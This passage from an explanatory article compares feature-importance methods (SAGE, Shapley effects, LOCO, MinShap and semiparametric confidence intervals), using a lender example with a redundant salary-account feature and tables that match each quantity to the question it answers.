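| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.487 |
| Permutation importance | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.486 |
| One feature at a time | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.872 | 0.487 |
| Retraining without each feature | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.262 | −0.037 | −0.454 |

SAGE was best or second best on every dataset, but its lead over permutation importance was tiny. The test also doesn't separate the methods well, because the random sets varied greatly in size and larger sets usually predict better. Even a method that gave every feature the same score could do well. The poor results in the last row are more informative. When many features overlap, removing any one of them hardly changes the accuracy, so the differences are mostly noise.

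Another experiment used SAGE values to identify corrupted features. The team corrupted one feature of the bank data at a time, for example by shifting the month by one or recording call length in seconds instead of minutes. The model's accuracy fell, and comparing SAGE values before and after showed which feature was responsible. Mean absolute SHAP is less suited to this, because a corrupted feature can still have a large effect on the model's output.

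### A redundant feature can score high

Now include the salary account (C), which always equals income in the lender's data and doesn't appear in the formula. Under the conditional rule, the account alone explains as much variance as income alone, 225, and adds nothing once income is known. Income's value is

⅓·225 + ⅙·250 + ⅙·0 + ⅓·0 = 116.67

and the account gets the same. Debt gets ⅓·100 + ⅔·125, which is also 116.67.

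| Features and rule | Income (A) | Debt (B) | Salary account (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 237.5 | 112.5 | |
| All three, marginal | 237.5 | 112.5 | 0 |
| All three, conditional | 116.67 | 116.67 | 116.67 |

In the last row, three features appear equally important, including one the model never uses. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls this kind of credit undesirable. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also objects that SAGE gives most features some importance, which makes the list of important features too long to use. Covert and colleagues had already argued that users may sometimes want unused features to receive credit. That seems right for someone who asks which features carry information about the score, since the account does.

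The three features' equal Shapley values are much more misleading for feature selection, because dropping one feature can have a very different effect from dropping another. If the lender drops either income or the account, but not both, and retrains the model, it loses no accuracy because the model can use the other feature instead. Retraining without debt raises the squared error by 125, and retraining without both income and the account raises it by 250.

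The marginal rule doesn't solve this problem, because it gives income the largest value, 237.5, although the account could replace it. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that using a global Shapley score to select features is a separate modelling decision, which the axioms don't justify by themselves. The user needs a quantity that matches the decision.

### Leaving one feature out

The most direct such quantity is leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO ("covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature). Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define it as

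LOCO(j) = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²]

where μ is the best predictor of Y from all the features and μ₋ⱼ is the best predictor without feature j. To estimate it, the user trains a model with the feature and another without it. In the lender's data, LOCO is 0 for income, 125 for debt and 0 for the account.

With squared error, the Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO values over all the smaller models that a feature could join. Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that this averaging adds expense without solving the problem of correlated features. Their example is Y = βX₁ + γX₂ + … + γX_d + noise, where each feature has a variance of 1. They ask how important X₁ is in four cases:

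| Coefficients | Features | LOCO of X₁ | Shapley value of X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only β is nonzero | Independent | β² | β² |
| Only β is nonzero | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
| Only γ is nonzero | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| Only γ is nonzero | Identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

In the second row, both methods make the only feature in the formula look unimportant. In the last row, the Shapley value credits a feature that isn't in the formula at all. With ten features and γ = 1, it gets 8.1. (Their paper gives γ²d² for this case, which is more than the whole variance there is to divide.)

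They also question the axioms. Most of the smaller models predict badly, so it isn't obvious why a feature's importance should depend on what it adds to them. It also isn't obvious why importances should add up to a total when features interact. A Shapley value of 7.2 is hard to interpret, whereas a LOCO value is the increase in error from dropping the feature.

These arguments for LOCO are good when someone is deciding whether to drop one feature, but weaker when someone wants to know what a group of overlapping features contributes. LOCO values of 0 for both income and the account could lead the lender to drop both, even though the pair has a LOCO value of 250. To address this, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, repeatedly adding the feature most correlated with the group, and computing LOCO for the whole group each time. For income, the sequence starts at 0 and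 jumps to 250 when the account is added, which shows that the two features are redundant with each other.

For general use, they recommend a version of LOCO divided by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In a linear model, this gives the squared coefficient, however strong the correlation, as long as it isn't perfect. With income and debt alone, it gives 250/0.25 = 1,000 for income, which is the average of the squared effects, 20² and 40². With the account included, it gives 0/0. The data then can't determine income's separate effect, and an undefined result arguably reflects that better than a small number would.

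### Taking the minimum instead of the average

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) keeps the Shapley procedure of adding features in many orders but replaces the average contribution with the smallest. A feature passes only if it adds something in every order. The paper's example is a chain in which X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and X₃ affects Y, with each link adding independent noise with variance 1. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ don't help predict Y.

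| Feature | Contributions over the six orders | Shapley value | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| X₂ | 1, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| X₃ | 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.83 | 1 |

To use the method on data, users draw K random orders of the features, train a new model each time they add a feature, and record the fall in loss. The method selects a feature if its smallest contribution is above a threshold, which is about 2.45 standard errors for a 5% error rate.

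MinShap assumes that if a feature adds nothing to some coalition, it also adds nothing to any larger one. Zheng and Raskutti call this null monotonicity and derive it from two conditions: the outcome must not affect any feature, and every statistical independence in the data must reflect the causal structure instead of an accidental cancellation. Interactions can break the assumption. For example, if Y is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone predicts Y. Both coins then have a minimum of 0, so MinShap drops them, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

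The selected set is also guaranteed to be sufficient only if exactly one smallest set of features predicts as well as all of them. The lender has two such sets, income with debt and the account with debt. MinShap gives debt 100 and both income and the account 0, so it selects only debt and loses most of the accuracy. LOCO has the same weakness. Users of either method should therefore look for duplicate features first, or remove features one at a time and recompute after each removal.

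In simulations with 20 features and 3,000 rows, MinShap selected the right features more accurately than LOCO, the Lasso and a test based on covariances. Its selections were also more stable than LOCO's or the covariance test's. The average overlap between the sets selected in different simulations ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 for MinShap and from 0.67 to 0.74 for LOCO. The Lasso was even more stable than MinShap in three of the four models tested, but its accuracy was low in all but the simplest. Repeating LOCO on many subsamples made it about as good as MinShap, but took much longer.

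The advantage shrank when many features were relevant, and LOCO did better with small samples. On California house prices, MinShap with random forests kept only three of eight features, and its prediction error was 8% higher than with the seven that LOCO selected. MinShap seems best suited to cases where a short, stable list of features matters more than a small gain in accuracy.

### Confidence intervals

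All these importances are estimates from a limited sample, so a feature's rank may be due to chance. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for a quantity it calls conditional SAGE. This quantity is the Shapley effect, because the loss used to define it compares predictions with the model's own output instead of the actual outcome.

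The method divides the data into three parts. For each part, it uses the other two to estimate how the features depend on each other, then computes each row's contributions over 30 random feature orders. To correct the bias from averaging a limited number of background draws, it splits the draws into two halves and multiplies their errors instead of squaring one error. The estimate is the average contribution over all rows, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side.

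The proof that these intervals are valid in large samples assumes that:

- the features are continuous, and their density stays above zero on a bounded region;
- the fitted model and the estimated dependence between features both approach the truth faster than n^(−1/4);
- a feature's contribution varies between rows, with a finite variance.

The first assumption excludes yes/no features like the lender's. The last excludes any feature whose true importance is 0, since it contributes 0 for every row. Verdinelli and Wasserman explain that squared quantities generally have this problem. Near zero, the estimate follows a different distribution and converges at a different speed. They know of no interval that is both valid and as short as it should be, so they widen the interval a little. In Gnasso's simulations, even without this widening, the test wrongly flagged an irrelevant feature only 5%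 of the time, the intended rate.

With 500 rows and five independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of simulations. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other. More data made coverage worse in a separate set of simulations, where it fell for the first feature from 76% with 500 rows to 46% with 2,000.

Gnasso attributes this to the difficulty of estimating conditional distributions when features are nearly identical. The random orders may be a simpler explanation. The model was 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃, with x₁ and x₂ correlated, so x₁ adds 8.41 if it comes before x₂ and 0.76 if it comes after. If all the rows in each part of the data share the same 30 orders, as the paper's formula suggests, chance variation in how often x₁ comes before x₂ adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.40. This error doesn't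 shrink as rows are added, and the reported standard errors don't include it. Combining it with those standard errors gives a total spread of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43 for 500, 1,000 and 2,000 rows, close to the 0.51, 0.46 and 0.46 that Gnasso observed. If this is the cause, pairing each order with its reverse should largely fix the intervals. Gnasso instead recommends treating features with a correlation above about 0.9 as a group, or estimating the standard error by resampling.

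Even a reliable interval would not show that a feature is necessary. In another simulation, the model 2x₁ + x₃ did not use x₂, which had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The conditional importance of x₂ was 1.28, and the method found it significant in all 60 runs. A marginal version, whose true value is 0, was significant in 5% of runs. On real data about concrete strength and house prices, all eight features in each dataset were significant, so the results were little help in choosing a smaller set of features.

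### Matching the quantity to the question

The last column gives the results for income, debt and the salary account, with outcomes equal to the lender's scores.

| Question | Quantity | Method | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far does each feature typically move the output? | Average size of the local values | Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 15, 10, 0 |
| Which features carry information about the output? | Variance of the best guess from S | Shapley effects | 116.67 each |
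| Which inputs make this model accurate? | Fall in loss when the model receives S | SAGE, marginal | 237.5, 112.5, 0 |
| Which features carry the information that makes it accurate? | Fall in loss when S is known | SAGE, conditional | 116.67 each |
| What would dropping one feature cost after retraining? | Rise in the lowest achievable loss | LOCO | 0, 125, 0 |
| What would dropping a group cost after retraining? | The same, for the group | LOCO for groups | 250 for A and C together |
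| Does a feature add something whatever else is known? | Smallest contribution to any coalition | MinShap | 0, 100, 0 |
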